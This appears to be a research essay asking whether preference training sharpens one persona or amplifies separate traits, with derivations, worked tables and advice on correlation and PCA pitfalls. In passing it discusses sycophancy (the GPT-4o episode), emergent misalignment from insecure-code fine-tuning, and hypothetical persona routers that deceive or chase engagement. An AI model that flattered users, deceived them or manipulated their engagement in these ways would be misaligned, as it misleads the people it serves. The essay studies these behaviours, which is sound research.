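# Does preference training sharpen one character or amplify separate traits?

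## What are the two explanations of how preference training changes a model's traits?

Preference training is a late stage in making an AI assistant. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better, then adjust a language model to produce more responses like the better ones. Much of the difference between a raw text predictor and an assistant comes from this stage, which changes many traits at once. A model may become warmer, wordier, more careful about medical questions and quicker to agree with the user, although nobody specified that combination as the goal.

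Two explanations could account for such a bundle of changes. Under single-character sharpening, training concentrates the model on one of the many characters it can play, so that character's traits appear together. Under trait-specific amplification, training strengthens each trait that the judgements favour and leaves the others unchanged. The difference matters to a developer who wants to make an assistant less sycophantic. Reducing its flattery may also change its caution or humour under the first explanation, but not under the second.

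### From base model to preference training

Developers first train a neural network on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and only incidentally answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares a base model with one that has had post-training, or further training after pretraining. Both receive the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and stray web-page text. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

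Post-training is the training a model gets after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers gather example conversations with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns the format of question and reply from these examples, but they don't show which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid.

Preference training supplies that information. Raters (people, or another AI model standing in for them) read a prompt x with two responses and choose one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption is that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

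P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model is only a proxy for what raters like, as Lambert stresses, and a strong enough optimiser will find responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, the reference model, and penalise the trained model for departing from it. The quantity to maximise is

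average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. Writing Q for the reference model and P for the trained one,

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Every response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, one of them a point ahead in reward. With β at 0.5 the better one ends up about seven times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1 about 22,000 times. Real training runs only approximate this solution.

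Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has the same target and skips the separate reward model. One can rearrange the solution so that the difference in reward between two responses appears as a difference in log-probabilities:

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β · [log(P(a | x)/Q(a | x)) − log(P(b | x)/Q(b | x))]

Substituting the right-hand side into the formula for a rater's choice gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats RLHF and DPO as nearly equivalent in their effect on a model's character because both methods use the same kind of judgement.

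### Traits and personas

A trait here means a tendency scored over many prompts. To measure sycophancy, for example, a researcher asks a model several hundred factual questions, objects to each correct answer, and counts how often the model abandons it. The trait score is the rate of these reversals, because a single reversal is only weak evidence of a tendency.

A persona is a character, with a profile of traits, that a language model can enact. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. In a story that the model completes, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has been quietly seeking the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of a man who is ambitious,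 evasive, and too polite to refuse. Because these traits belong to one person, whatever David does next should fit all of them.

### The two hypotheses

Both hypotheses become exact if one treats the reference model as a mixture of personas. Let persona c have weight w(c), and let Q_c(y | x) be the way c would answer:

Q(y | x) = Σ w(c) · Q_c(y | x)

Substituting this into the exact solution above gives another mixture, with two differences. First, the weight of each persona becomes w(c) · Z_c(x)/Z(x), where Z_c(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over that persona's own answers. This is selection among personas, because those whose answers score well gain weight. Second, each persona's answer distribution becomes Q_c(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z_c(x), which shifts it towards high-reward answers. This is amplification within each persona. The same objective produces both effects, and their proportions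 depend on whether reward varies more between personas or within them.

The formula also implies that, on a prompt where every response earns the same reward, the exact solution is the reference model. So if training on some prompts changes a model's behaviour on very different ones, the cause is how the network generalises. Training on one prompt can affect others because all prompts share the same parameters. The two hypotheses are competing claims about that generalisation.

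Single-character sharpening is the claim that preference training raises the weight of one persona across all kinds of prompts, including those far from the training data, while leaving how that persona answers roughly unchanged. The claim is false if a rewarded trait changes a lot while the same character's other traits do not, or if the trained model's trait profile matches no character the reference model could play.

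Trait-specific amplification is the claim that preference training changes each trait according to the reward on that trait, and changes an unrewarded trait only to the extent that the rewarded responses display it. The claim is false if rewarding one trait regularly causes spillover, meaning shifts in other traits that the training responses don't display at all. Anthropic's early work is a natural place to look for spillover. In the lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert recalls that the company set three targets in 2021, helpful, honest and harmless, and that its 2022 RLHF paper optimised human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness but expressly set honesty aside.

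Most real training will fall between the two explanations, so the question is how much of the change in traits comes from changes in how heavily the model weights each character.

The word "sharpening" needs some care. A shift is a movement in the mean of a trait score. Sharpening is a fall in the spread between samples, that is, between responses drawn repeatedly from one model. Suppose a reference model plays a blunt character half the time and a warm one the other half, with average warmth of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale and a variance of 0.25 within each character. Training could raise the average from 3.0 to 3.8 by either route:

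| | Mean warmth | Variance between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, half blunt and half warm | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| After selection, 90% warm | 3.8 | 0.61 |
| After amplification, both characters 0.8 warmer | 3.8 | 1.25 |

Both explanations produce the same averages, and the spread does not always distinguish them either. If the warm character had started at 10% and risen to 50%, selection would have widened the spread from 0.61 to 1.25, and begun to narrow it only as the character became dominant.

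Lambert's lecture describes a character-training project in which a model had to embody one of two traits without naming its choice, and a second model judged which trait each of 25,000 responses showed. The scores of about 150 traits were further apart after training than before, which suggests the model had developed stronger preferences among them. This wider spread across traits does not establish whether repeated samples became more alike.

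### The case for a single character

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026, crediting the underlying idea to several earlier writers. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. *The persona selection model*, the LessWrong version of the post, describes this process in Bayesian terms. A base model holds a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example, a prompt x with a response y, is evidence that adds weight to hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y and reduces the weight of those that predict the opposite. The result of post-training is still a distribution, which the current conversation conditions further.

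For that reason, the authors deny that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts. The claim that preference training sharpens a single character is stronger than theirs, and it could be false without much weakening their account. Readers tend to take them to be making the stronger claim. For example, *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies their model by saying that "Claude is an extremely specific guy".

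The Bayesian step is the main part of the explanation because it shows how training can change traits that raters did not reward. For example, raters might favour responses in which the speaker admits a mistake. In ordinary text, people who do this are perhaps also more patient and less boastful than average. If training raises the weight of such people, the model also becomes more patient. Marks and colleagues find support in experiments with narrow fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment), but the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code (inoculation prompting). This fits the Bayesian step because sabotage is evidence about the coder's character only if nobody requested it.

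A commenter under the LessWrong version objects that one could have told an equally good story had the results come out the other way. Most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so a model that stayed friendly would also have looked like a success for the theory. The authors answer that the training examples look deliberate, and that what counts is the change from the model's starting point, whatever the base rate of malice. I̶n̶

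The reply holds in Bayesian terms, because a character gains weight whenever it was more likely than the average character to have written the response, however rare it was to begin with. Further evidence for this view comes from a model trained on archaic bird names, which went on to write as though it were the 19th century. The commenter concedes that this case is harder to explain away. Still, the rule determines only the direction of a change, not how far the companion traits should move, which makes the theory hard to refute.

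A separate argument concerns simplicity. Randomly initialised networks can learn goal-directed behaviour from nothing, as they do in chess and Go, so why should a language model lean on personas? Marks and colleagues answer that persona simulation is already there after pretraining and is flexible enough to serve almost any combination of goals and beliefs. Post-training, by contrast, is narrow. Nearly all of it consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant, and the behaviours that developers reward are ones a human-like character could plausibly show. Deep learning probably favours the reuse of existing machinery, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. I find this persuasive as far as it goes

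, but it covers each behaviour separately. Even if some character would give each rewarded response, it might not be the same character every time.

The remaining argument is that post-training mostly elicits what a model has already learned. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. They cite work by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, and work by Donoway and colleagues in which small models seemed to acquire chess skills from scratch. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations detected emotional content as accurately in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions, and presents this as direct support for persona selection. The result does support elicitation, but it does little to separate the two hypotheses, because training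 that amplified warmth alone would also need a representation of warmth to work on. The same is true of the finding that internal directions for particular traits, and for assistant-like character in general, exist before post-training.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is more relevant. After training on stories with contrasting characters, models took on the behaviour of whichever character more resembled an assistant. They did so even when the trigger for the behaviour came in the first message of a conversation, though less often than in longer exchanges. The Assistant thus acquired a trait because it resembled a character, without any reward on its own responses. But these models were trained on stories, and preference data contain much less information about who is speaking.

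### The case for separate traits

Trait-specific amplification has no comparable founding document. Nobody seems to have defended it yet in the strict form given above, so the case for it has to rest on how preference training works and what developers do.

Preference training rewards individual responses, based on raters' comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that raters usually judge helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, which are properties of an answer. Guidelines do not generally tell them to pick what a wise and honest character would say. A rater may score the more agreeable answer higher but prefer, over months of use, an adviser who pushes back. The essay suggests that this mismatch is one likely reason RLHF produces sycophancy.

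The mathematics is compatible with the separate-traits explanation. Suppose the reward is a sum of separate terms for traits such as warmth, caution and length. Then exp(r/β) is a product with one factor for each term, and each factor multiplies the odds of responses that have that feature, whichever character might have written them. Length is the clearest example. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF, and a reward model that overvalues long answers will favour them whether the character is grumpy or friendly, so training can make answers longer without changing the character.

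Sycophancy is a less clear example. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings, that flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The ratings may have amplified a single trait by rewarding it, or they may equally have brought out a flatterer, a character common in fiction. To tell which happened, one would have to look at traits that flatterers have but thumbs-up ratings don't reward, such as speaking ill of people behind their backs. Lambert's account of the episode doesn't include such a measurement.

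The rewarded traits may not fit together, because the reward model learns from raters with different preferences. If one rater favours hedged answers and another favours confident ones, on different prompts, the combined reward may not describe any one character. The LessWrong essay suggests that such contradictory signals could widen the range of characters a model draws on, which would be the reverse of sharpening. However, the essay presents no experiments and reasons within the persona selection model, so it offers an argument against one dominant character and only indirectly an argument for separate traits.

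Marks and colleagues list traits that developers might want in an assistant but that few fictional characters have: comfort with being switched off, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and ease without lasting memory. They advise writing new characters with these traits into the training text. This is sensible advice, but in giving it they concede that training can select a character only if the model has one available to select. *LLMs roleplay characters* observes that the first proper chatbot had no training data about the persona it was meant to play, since fictional robots behaved quite differently. A defender of the single-character explanation can reply that a model can combine familiar traits into a new character, as a novelist does. But if training builds that character by rewarding one trait at a time, the result is hard to distinguish from trait-specific amplification.

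Developers' own practice partly supports the same view. In a 2024 post on Claude's character, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic says its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Amanda Askell, who worked on that training, said in an interview that she writes down a trait and the model generates questions to which it is relevant. The model then produces answers and ranks them by how well they show the trait. This method treats each trait as a separate unit. Yet the need for close checking suggests that the effect of adding a trait was not obvious in advance. Researchers who expected each trait to leave the others unchanged would have less to check.

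Lambert also shows how several versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each fine-tuned towards a different personality, respond when asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version mocks the user's bodybuilding ambitions, the poetic one talks of rivers carving stone, and the caring one suggests healthier approaches, but they all decline the request. Fine-tuning changed the model's manner without removing its caution, as we would expect if the traits were separable. However, this is only one prompt, chosen for a slide, and the starting model had already learned to refuse.

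### What the persona selection authors doubt

In *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less confident about how complete the account is and whether it will still hold after longer and heavier post-training. The full post discusses both questions.

Output filters are a possible gap in the one-character explanation. Marks and colleagues suggest that training a model never to produce sexual content may result in a simulation of characters with a filter on its output. They regard this as a lightweight change that adds no new agent, which is fair. But a filter that blocks one kind of content and changes nothing else is purely trait-specific amplification, so the example supports the separate-traits explanation more than they acknowledge.

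Their own experiments show that post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. Given the opening lines of instructions for making anthrax, without any dialogue format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject. In another test, the model continues the user's side of a conversation in which a coin flip decides whether the user will pose a harmless probability problem (heads) or ask for help poisoning a city's water (tails). It writes "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model stayed near even odds over 50 variants of the test. They accept that this counts against the view of a post-trained model as a pure predictor of text, and propose that the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers. That may be right, but a theory that allows both filters, which change one trait alone, and leaks, which change a trait everywhere, can fit nearly any pattern of trait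 scores unless someone specifies beforehand which to expect.

The "router" is a more serious difficulty. Here post-training builds a mechanism that chooses which persona to enact. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might have several personas, estimate whether the user is getting bored, and switch personas when boredom seems likely. None of the personas needs to care about engagement. In a second example, about honesty, a persona called Alice knows about events up to 2025, and one called Bob knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice in general and switch to Bob, who can deny that knowledge without lying, whenever the Olympics come up.

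Marks and colleagues reply that a router would be crude compared with the personas it controls, would probably fail on unfamiliar inputs, and would have a goal predictable from the training. The model would still be behaving as some persona at any given moment. This limits the danger, but it doesn't show that the model has a single character. A trait score averages over many prompts, so a model that switches between Alice and Bob will have an average profile that matches neither. Its traits may then appear to change separately, even though each response comes from an intact character. It is also unclear whether routers must stay crude. When a commenter asked why there should be nothing between a simple router and a full alien agent, Marks and colleagues agreed that they had described only points on a spectrum.

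They expect heavier post-training to weaken the argument from elicitation, since more training gives models more opportunity to learn things that no persona supplied. They are less sure about the argument from reuse. New models are pretrained on text about their predecessors, so the concept of an AI assistant may grow richer and remain convenient to build on. Their evidence so far is their impression that persona selection did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially. That impression deserves some weight because they work with these models every day, but it cannot show whether traits moved together.

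In the oddest of the difficult cases that Marks and colleagues discuss, Claude Haiku 4.5 is asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" Its reasoning finds the sum correct, but its answer begins by calling the sum incorrect, then apologises for the confusion and affirms that the statement is true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and note that Arcuschin and colleagues found similar reversals in several assistants. People rarely talk this way. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model is trying to portray one character from inconsistent instructions, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. One instruction is that the Assistant says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and the other is that the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful.

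That explanation is possible, and a single arithmetic mistake is weak evidence about traits such as warmth or caution. But if training can leave two incompatible tendencies in place, each strong enough to determine a sentence, then it has not settled on one character in that part of the model's behaviour. Trait-specific amplification would describe the case in almost the same way, without assuming an actor. The stage-direction account would have more support if the supposed suspicion of trick questions also appeared elsewhere, for example as extra wariness towards simple questions about history or spelling, because a suspicious character should be suspicious there too. Marks and colleagues do not report such a test.

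## What does each explanation predict, and when can a correlation tell them apart?

A test of that kind needs a prediction of how far, as well as in which direction, a trait will move when training rewards a different one. For an idealised model, the exact solution to penalised preference training gives this movement as a covariance. The two explanations differ on where that covariance comes from.

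### How fast a trait moves

Let λ stand for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and a trained model further from its starting point. The exact solution then reads

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Lambert derives the formula by rearranging the objective until the only part that depends on the trained model is a KL divergence between that model and the formula's right-hand side. That divergence is smallest when the two are identical. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Marks and colleagues use similar language, but they update a distribution over characters, while the formula updates a distribution over responses to one prompt.

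Now let t_j(y) be the score of response y on trait j, and m_j the model's average score. As λ grows, the probability of each response changes at the rate

dP(y)/dλ = P(y) · (r(y) − average r)

Responses that beat the model's current average reward gain probability, and the others lose it. Multiplying both sides by t_j(y) and adding up over all responses gives

dm_j/dλ = average of (t_j · r) − (average t_j) · (average r) = Cov(t_j, r)

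*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result and uses it to explain why preference training makes models more sycophantic. The covariance is calculated over the responses the model gives at that point in training. A trait increases whenever the responses that show it receive higher reward than average, even if no rater cares about the trait.

For a yes-or-no trait, they also give the exact change over a whole run:

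change = p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the trait's starting rate, M₁ is the average of exp(λr) among responses that show the trait, and M₀ is the same average among those that don't. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small when the trait starts out rare. With a reward of 1 for showing the trait and λ = ln 4, a trait that starts at 50% ends at 80%, but one that starts at 2% ends below 8%. So an unrewarded trait may stay flat because the reference model almost never showed it, in which case the flat rate is weak evidence for or against either explanation.

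Predicting the final result of training from the covariance at the start can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a model's responses are open-minded. Of these, 99% get a reward of 0 and 1% get a reward of 10, while every closed-minded response gets 1. Open-minded responses have a lower average reward (0.1 against 1), so light training makes them rarer. At λ = 1, however, training makes the responses with a reward of 10 so much more likely that about 99% of all responses end up open-minded. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen.

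They tested the direction of the effect on factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Next, they sampled N answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and rarer on the rest. This is decent support for the covariance rule for one trait. They did not score any companion traits, so the experiment doesn't test spillover.

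### Between personas and within them

Shapira and colleagues do not divide responses by character, so the next step is the report's own application of their result. Write the model as a mixture of personas, as before. The law of total covariance then splits the rate of change in two:

Cov(t_j, r) = Cov across personas of (average t_j, average r) + average within-persona Cov(t_j, r)

Both terms use the personas' current weights. The first is the contribution of selection among personas, which is large when characters with a lot of the trait earn high rewards. The second is the contribution of amplification within personas, which is large when a single character's answers earn higher rewards the more they show the trait.

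Single-character sharpening predicts that the first term dominates. Trait-specific amplification predicts that the second term dominates and that both terms are close to zero for an unrewarded trait.

Biologists have long analyzed natural selection in the same way. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines the effect of selection on an average trait as the covariance between the trait and fitness. *The Price Equation Program* divides the change in a population into selection between groups and selection among individuals within them. Here, personas correspond to groups, responses to individuals, and exp(λr) to fitness.

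The analogy is imperfect because a biologist can usually see the groups, whereas nobody observes which persona wrote a response. The split between change across personas and change within them also depends on how finely one divides the personas. Nearly all change is between personas if every slight variation in manner counts as a new one, and all of it is within a persona if the whole model counts as one. *R²A* (2026) also writes a model's behaviour as persona selection followed by persona realisation, and describes this as a functional decomposition that does not require two separate modules in the network. To make the split testable, a researcher has to fix the personas' trait profiles before training or look for consequences that don't depend on which personas are listed.

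### Two traits, worked through

In a simple example, politeness and open-mindedness are yes-or-no traits that each appear in half of the reference model's responses. The reward is 1 for a polite response and 0 otherwise, regardless of open-mindedness. With λ = ln 4, training multiplies the probability of every polite response by four before rescaling, so the share of polite responses rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The change in open-mindedness depends on how often the two traits occurred together in the reference model's responses.

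| Starting pattern | Both | Polite only | Open-minded only | Neither | Politeness after | Open-mindedness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Partly linked | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the four probabilities become 1.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16, so open-mindedness is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The reward doesn't depend on open-mindedness, so 80% of polite responses and 20% of impolite ones are open-minded both before and after training. We can therefore calculate the rise in open-mindedness more quickly by multiplying the 0.3 rise in politeness by the difference between these two rates, which gives 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. An experimenter can estimate the two rates from samples of the reference model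 and predict the spillover before training.

The third row could come from at least two different mechanisms, so the three rows can't simply be read as the single-character explanation, the separate-traits explanation and a compromise between them. In one mechanism, the model at first plays two characters equally often, a gracious one who is polite 89% of the time and open-minded 89% of the time, and a churlish one for whom both figures are 11%. Within each character's answers, the two traits are independent. The whole 0.18 rise in open-mindedness then comes from the model playing the gracious character more often. That also accounts for 0.18 of the 0.3 rise in politeness, and the other 0.12 comes from each character becoming politer. In the other mechanism, the model plays only one character, whose polite phrases ("I can see why you'd think that") tend to be open-minded as well. All the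 change then happens within that character, but the table is the same as with two characters.

Strict trait-specific amplification is consistent with the 0.68 correlation, since the polite responses that gained probability also displayed open-mindedness. Separating the two mechanisms requires prompts where training did not reward politeness, such as requests to weigh up two theories of a historical event, because any change there comes from generalisation. If training has brought forward a gracious character, the model should also consider both theories more fairly, which would not be expected if it had only learned a rewarded turn of phrase.

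Sharpening can succeed and still leave only a low correlation between traits across the finished assistant's responses. In the partly linked case, the correlation falls from 0.6 before training to 0.51 after it. If training continued until only the gracious character was left, the correlation would vanish, because the traits are unrelated within that character. The informative correlation is therefore the one in the reference model, before training.

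If training gives each trait a reward of 1, starting from the independent row, both rise together as λ increases. They are at 0.60, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 when λ is ln 1.5, ln 2, ln 3 and ln 4. Raters who like both traits are therefore enough to produce a perfect correlation across checkpoints. Within any one checkpoint the traits are still independent, so a response's politeness doesn't help predict its open-mindedness. Halving the reward for open-mindedness slows its rise (it ends at 0.67), but the correlation across checkpoints is still above 0.99.

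Linked traits can also look unrelated if we compare only their averages. If training starts from the partly linked row, rewards politeness at 1 and penalises open-mindedness at 0.6, the link raises open-mindedness exactly as fast as the penalty lowers it. At first, politeness therefore climbs while open-mindedness stays the same.

### Where real training departs from the formula

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms optimise only an approximation of the penalised objective. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, and warn that errors in the reward model could change the predicted effects.

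According to Lambert, DPO's loss only requires a wider gap between the chosen and the rejected response, and training often lowers the probability of both, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to behaviours that the preference data never covered. This "preference displacement" could move an unrewarded trait in a direction that neither explanation predicts, but Lambert says its exact impact is not well understood.

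Generalisation from one prompt to another through shared parameters is a bigger departure from strict trait-specific amplification. The single-character explanation predicts that the traits of one character will change together across prompts, but traits might also change together for other reasons. For example, polite answers tend to be longer than blunt ones, and a network that learns to write at length in one setting may do so everywhere, which would affect every trait that a judge associates with thoroughness. Spillover on distant prompts would therefore refute strict trait-specific amplification without establishing single-character sharpening. Establishing that would also require the traits that change to match a character's profile and traits outside the profile to stay the same.

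### Why trends mislead

Most of the available evidence consists of averages from a handful of checkpoints or models, which usually have a trend. Suppose five successive checkpoints score 10, 22, 30, 41 and 50 on warmth, and 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 on caution. These scores correlate at 0.97. But the changes between checkpoints are 12, 8, 11 and 9 for warmth, and 1, 2, 1 and 3 for caution. These correlate at −0.76, meaning warmth tended to gain more when caution gained less.

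The first correlation is high because both series rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be highly correlated. The second comes from only four steps. Two unrelated series of four numbers produce a correlation at least that strong about a quarter of the time, so these data can't settle whether warmth suppresses caution.

Taking differences is sensible, but if a persona gains weight smoothly through training, the common trend is the effect one hopes to find, and differencing removes most of it and leaves mainly measurement noise. To avoid this, one can train the same model several times with different random seeds (which change, for instance, the order of the data) and compare the runs at the same step. If runs that are unusually warm at step 500 also tend to be unusually cautious at step 500, the trend can't be responsible, because every run has had the same amount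 of training.

### Four sets of scores to correlate

A correlation between traits is measured across a set of things, and published claims are not always clear about which set. Four sets are common, and a strong correlation in one implies little about the others.

The closest estimate of the covariance in the formula comes from sampling many responses from one checkpoint to one prompt. If polite answers to a question about vaccines also tend to be open-minded, then rewarding politeness on that question should raise open-mindedness. The responses have to share a prompt. Across many prompts, caution and formality will correlate simply because medical questions call for both. Length can also create a correlation, as can a judge that scores both traits from the same text and lets its impression of one influence its score for the other. A good precaution is to score the traits in different turns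 of one conversation, such as politeness in the first answer and open-mindedness in the fourth, on a new subject. A character that persists should produce a correlation across turns, but a model that imitates its own earlier tone might produce one too.

Correlations across checkpoints of one training run show only whether two traits changed at the same time. Anything else that changes during training could explain the correlation, especially a reward that favours both traits. These correlations are more useful when the traits change direction. If warmth rises, falls and rises again because the developers altered the data, and caution follows it each time, the match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

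Comparing sizes within a model family holds the data and training recipe roughly constant. But larger models are more capable, so any trait that depends on understanding the question will tend to increase with size. Shapira and colleagues note that earlier work found sycophancy rising both with model size and after preference training. Another trait that increases with size will correlate with sycophancy across the family even if training on one never affects the other. Families also tend to have only four or five sizes, so the problem of trends applies here too.

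Comparing models from different developers adds data points, but fewer than the number of models suggests. Developers choose bundles of traits, and a company that rewards warmth may also reward caution for commercial reasons. Developers also borrow from one another. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, with rejected responses from a small one, Qwen 3 0.6B. Both projects would therefore reward any trait on which the two Qwen models differ. If Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 had similar profiles, they would not be two independent cases. When developers agree about what an assistant should be like, traits can correlate strongly across models even if they are not linked inside any of them.

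### Principal components and their traps

Twenty traits give 190 pairwise correlations, which researchers usually summarise by principal component analysis. The method first standardises the scores to put the traits on a common scale. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models (the first principal component), then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures. Because the scores are standardised, the eigenvalues add up to the number of traits.

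For two traits with a positive correlation ρ, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The first component therefore explains 80% of the variance when the correlation is 0.6, and 50% when it is zero. For ten traits that all correlate at 0.3, the first component explains 37%. Weights can be negative, so a component with a positive weight for warmth and a negative weight for bluntness may still represent one character.

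If preference training sharpens a single character, we would expect a large first component, because a model that moves from one persona towards another moves along a line in trait space. But many other things can also produce a large first component, including model size and response bias, which raises or lowers all the questionnaire scores together. Finding that one factor runs through a range of alignment behaviours across models therefore doesn't by itself identify the factor.

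Some first component always exists, so a researcher also needs to know how large it would be by chance. Parallel analysis estimates this by simulation:

1. Create a table of random numbers with as many rows (models) and columns (traits) as the real one, and no links between columns. Shuffling each column of the real table separately also works.
2. Compute the eigenvalues.
3. Repeat a thousand times or so.
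4. Keep a real component only if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

If twenty traits were unrelated, each principal component would explain 5% of the variance in a very large sample of models. In a sample of 50 models, the first component would explain about 12% by chance, and in a sample of ten, about a quarter.

The problem gets worse when there are fewer models than traits. Two points always lie on a line, so with two models the first component captures 100% of the variance, whatever the traits. With n models there are at most n − 1 components, so the first captures at least 1/(n − 1) of the variance, or 25% for five models. The weights are also unstable, so leaving out one model can change which traits appear to belong to the component. Testing more traits doesn't help, because the number of models stays the same.

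Parallel analysis assumes that the rows are independent, but checkpoints from one run are not, because each starts where the last one stopped. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed random walks in spaces with many more dimensions than steps. Although no direction in such a walk is special, the k-th component of a long walk explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is about 60% for the first component and nearly 80% for the first two combined. When the walk also has a steady drift, the first component aligns with the drift.

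The 60% figure was meant for network parameters, which number in the millions, so twenty trait scores over eight checkpoints won't reproduce it exactly. But a first component that explains 60% of the variation between checkpoints might still be only random wandering. The right comparison is with simulated random walks of the same length and number of traits, rather than with independent noise.

*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza evolution, offers a partial remedy, which is to fit the components on the first half of the walk and measure how much variance they capture in the second half. For a purely random walk, the first component's apparent dominance largely disappears. A steady drift would still pass this check because it points the same way in both halves. Rewarding two traits independently produces such a drift, so the check can rule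 out a random walk but can't tell whether the traits belong to one character or were each rewarded separately.

### Rewarding one trait at a time

All of these confounds arise because something other than the researcher decides which traits to reward. The researcher can avoid them by doing several preference-training runs and choosing a different trait to reward in each. Every run would use the same reference model, a base model given a short round of supervised fine-tuning so that it can hold a conversation. The researcher would then score all the traits at every checkpoint, including those the run did not reward.

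Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model learns how to value agreeing responses relative to correcting ones only from pairs that contain one of each. The same should hold for politeness, so each pair in the politeness run should compare a polite response with an impolite one. The two should match in length, open-mindedness and any other quality raters might like. Otherwise the run will unintentionally reward those qualities along with politeness.

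For small λ, the formula predicts the whole table of results from the reference model alone. Suppose that model plays two characters equally often. One is polite 80% of the time, open-minded 70% and blunt in its opinions 40%. For the other, the figures are 20%, 30% and 60%. Within each character the three traits are unrelated. The initial rate of change of each trait per unit of λ is then:

| Trait rewarded | Politeness | Open-mindedness | Bluntness |
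|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Bluntness | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.25 |

Under strict trait-specific amplification of unrelated traits, every off-diagonal entry would be zero. Here the spillover is symmetric. Rewarding politeness raises open-mindedness as fast as rewarding open-mindedness raises politeness, because the covariance doesn't depend on the order of the two traits. The sign of the spillover depends on whether the two traits tend to occur together in the characters, so bluntness falls when training rewards politeness or open-mindedness.

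The table even answers the question of how much of a rewarded trait's own change comes from the shift between characters. If there are only two characters and no links within them, then for politeness this part equals

(0.06 × −0.03) / (−0.02) = 0.09

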